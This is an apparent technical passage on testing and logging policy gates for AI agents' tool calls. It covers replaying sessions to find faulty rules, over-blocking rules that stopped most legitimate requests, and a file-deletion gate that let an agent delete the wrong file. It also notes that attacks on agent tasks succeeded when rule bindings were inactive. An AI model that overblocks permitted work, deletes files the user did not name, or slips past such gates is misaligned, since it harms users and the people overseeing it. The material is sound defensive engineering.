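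Recorded sessions contain combinations of tools and values that no tester would invent. To test a canonicalizer on them, the software evaluates the rules on each session twice, once with exact equality and once with normalized values, and lists the calls whose decision changes. A person then reads the list. If a call changes from "refuse" to "allow", normalization has either fixed a false mismatch or introduced a false match. If a call changes from "allow" to "refuse", it now matches either a block, revocation or limit that exact equality missed, or one that applies to someone else. The same method can compare two versions of a canonicalizer.

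Before deployment, Yu and colleagues replay their rules over sessions in which an agent ran without them, using only sessions where the agent completed its task. Each pair of rule and tool gets a warning if the rule would have refused 90% or more of the calls to that tool. The replay needs no language model. It tracks state as the live gate would, so a confirmation used up by one call is not available to the next.

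This caught one faulty rule for a telephone company's agent. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. On replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests. The same condition on another tool, `resume_line`, blocked none of 44 calls, so the right repair was to remove the condition from the payment request tool and keep it on `resume_line`.

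The warning level is a matter of judgment. One airline rule stayed below it despite refusing five of six bookings in successful sessions. Most refusals by the airline rules came from a stricter reading of the policy, under which each change needs its own confirmation. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and it gives no information about a tool that no successful session used.

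Tests must include legitimate sessions even when a rule is meant to stop attacks. The broader check stopped every attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, but with it Yu and colleagues' agent completed only 14.3% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 90.5% without any rules. A Slack assistant spends much of its time writing to channels and opening links that it found by reading, and the attacks relied on the same behavior.

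The telephone rule and the Slack result both concern bindings (which condition a rule attaches to which tool) rather than formatting, so no canonicalizer could have repaired them. When a replay shows a high refusal rate, the tester should check the binding before loosening the comparison.

One fault in the same experiments was in the comparison itself. The gate assumed the user had named a file if its number appeared anywhere in the request as a separate word, outside a date. Some requests contained numbered lists, so the gate let an agent delete files 1 and 2 because the user had numbered two items. In another session, it blocked the deletion of file 11, which the user had asked for, and the agent then deleted file 1. The strings were equal in every case, but the agent's was a file number and the user's was a position in a list. Ma and colleagues left very short numbers and strings out of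 one of their tests because these can match by chance. A rule author can require the surrounding words to identify the number as a file, or have the system ask the user.

Rules with temporal conditions need these tests more than ordinary Cedar policies do, because they lose Cedar's automated analysis. InfoQ reports that AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for this reason. The analysis would not have covered an external canonicalizer anyway, since the policy receives only the canonicalizer's output.

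Replaying calls one after another can also hide timing faults. InfoQ describes a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks them, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The replay therefore has to reproduce the original order and overlap of requests and responses, and a few tests should send calls at the same time.

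### What to record in operation

Finding a false match after the fact requires a log that keeps more than the decision. For the recipient in Anna's payment, an entry could contain:

| Record | Example | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw value | "Anna.Ruiz@example.com" | recomputing the standard form after a correction |
| Standard forms | strict "anna.ruiz@example.com", loose "annaruiz@example.com" | seeing what the rule compared |
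| Versions | canonicalizer 3, payment service 12 | finding every decision that a faulty version affected |
| Matching event | confirmation at step 0, with its raw value | checking that the user meant this payee |
| Near misses | none | finding false mismatches and attempted attacks |
| Receipt | customer number and amount paid | detecting a tool that read the value differently |

A near miss is a comparison that almost succeeds, such as when two values match loosely but not strictly, or when an earlier confirmation agrees with the payment in every field except one. If that field is the amount and the two amounts differ by a factor of exactly 100, the agent or the canonicalizer has probably confused euros with cents. If an allowed call soon follows a refused one and differs from it only in punctuation, the refusal was probably a false mismatch. An address that differs from a confirmed one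 by a single letter or a moved "@" may be an attack, and loosening the canonicalizer to accept it would then let the attack succeed.

To find false matches, which don't show up among the near misses, someone has to sample the calls that the rule allowed although the raw values differed, and compare the customer numbers or receipts. The canonicalizer made a permit rule more permissive only on these calls, so there are far fewer to search than if all allowed calls were included. Each error found there or among the near misses becomes a new pair in the test list.

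A jump in near misses for one field often means that a tool has changed its format. A comparison that never refuses anything may be reading an argument that doesn't exist. In one set of rules from Yu and colleagues, five of six bindings were inactive for this reason, and attacks succeeded about as often with the rules (7.7%) as without them (7.3%). Counting how often each comparison finds a value on both sides would expose this on the first day.

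Such a log is sensitive. According to InfoQ, AWS expects anyone who runs Dogwood outside its own service to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for fields and actions, durable storage, logged decisions, separation between customers and a limit on how long histories are kept. The raw value is often the most private part of an entry, but it is also the input required by a corrected canonicalizer. The operator should keep it for at least the longest lookback period of any rule, which may be an hour for a payment confirmation and years for a block list.
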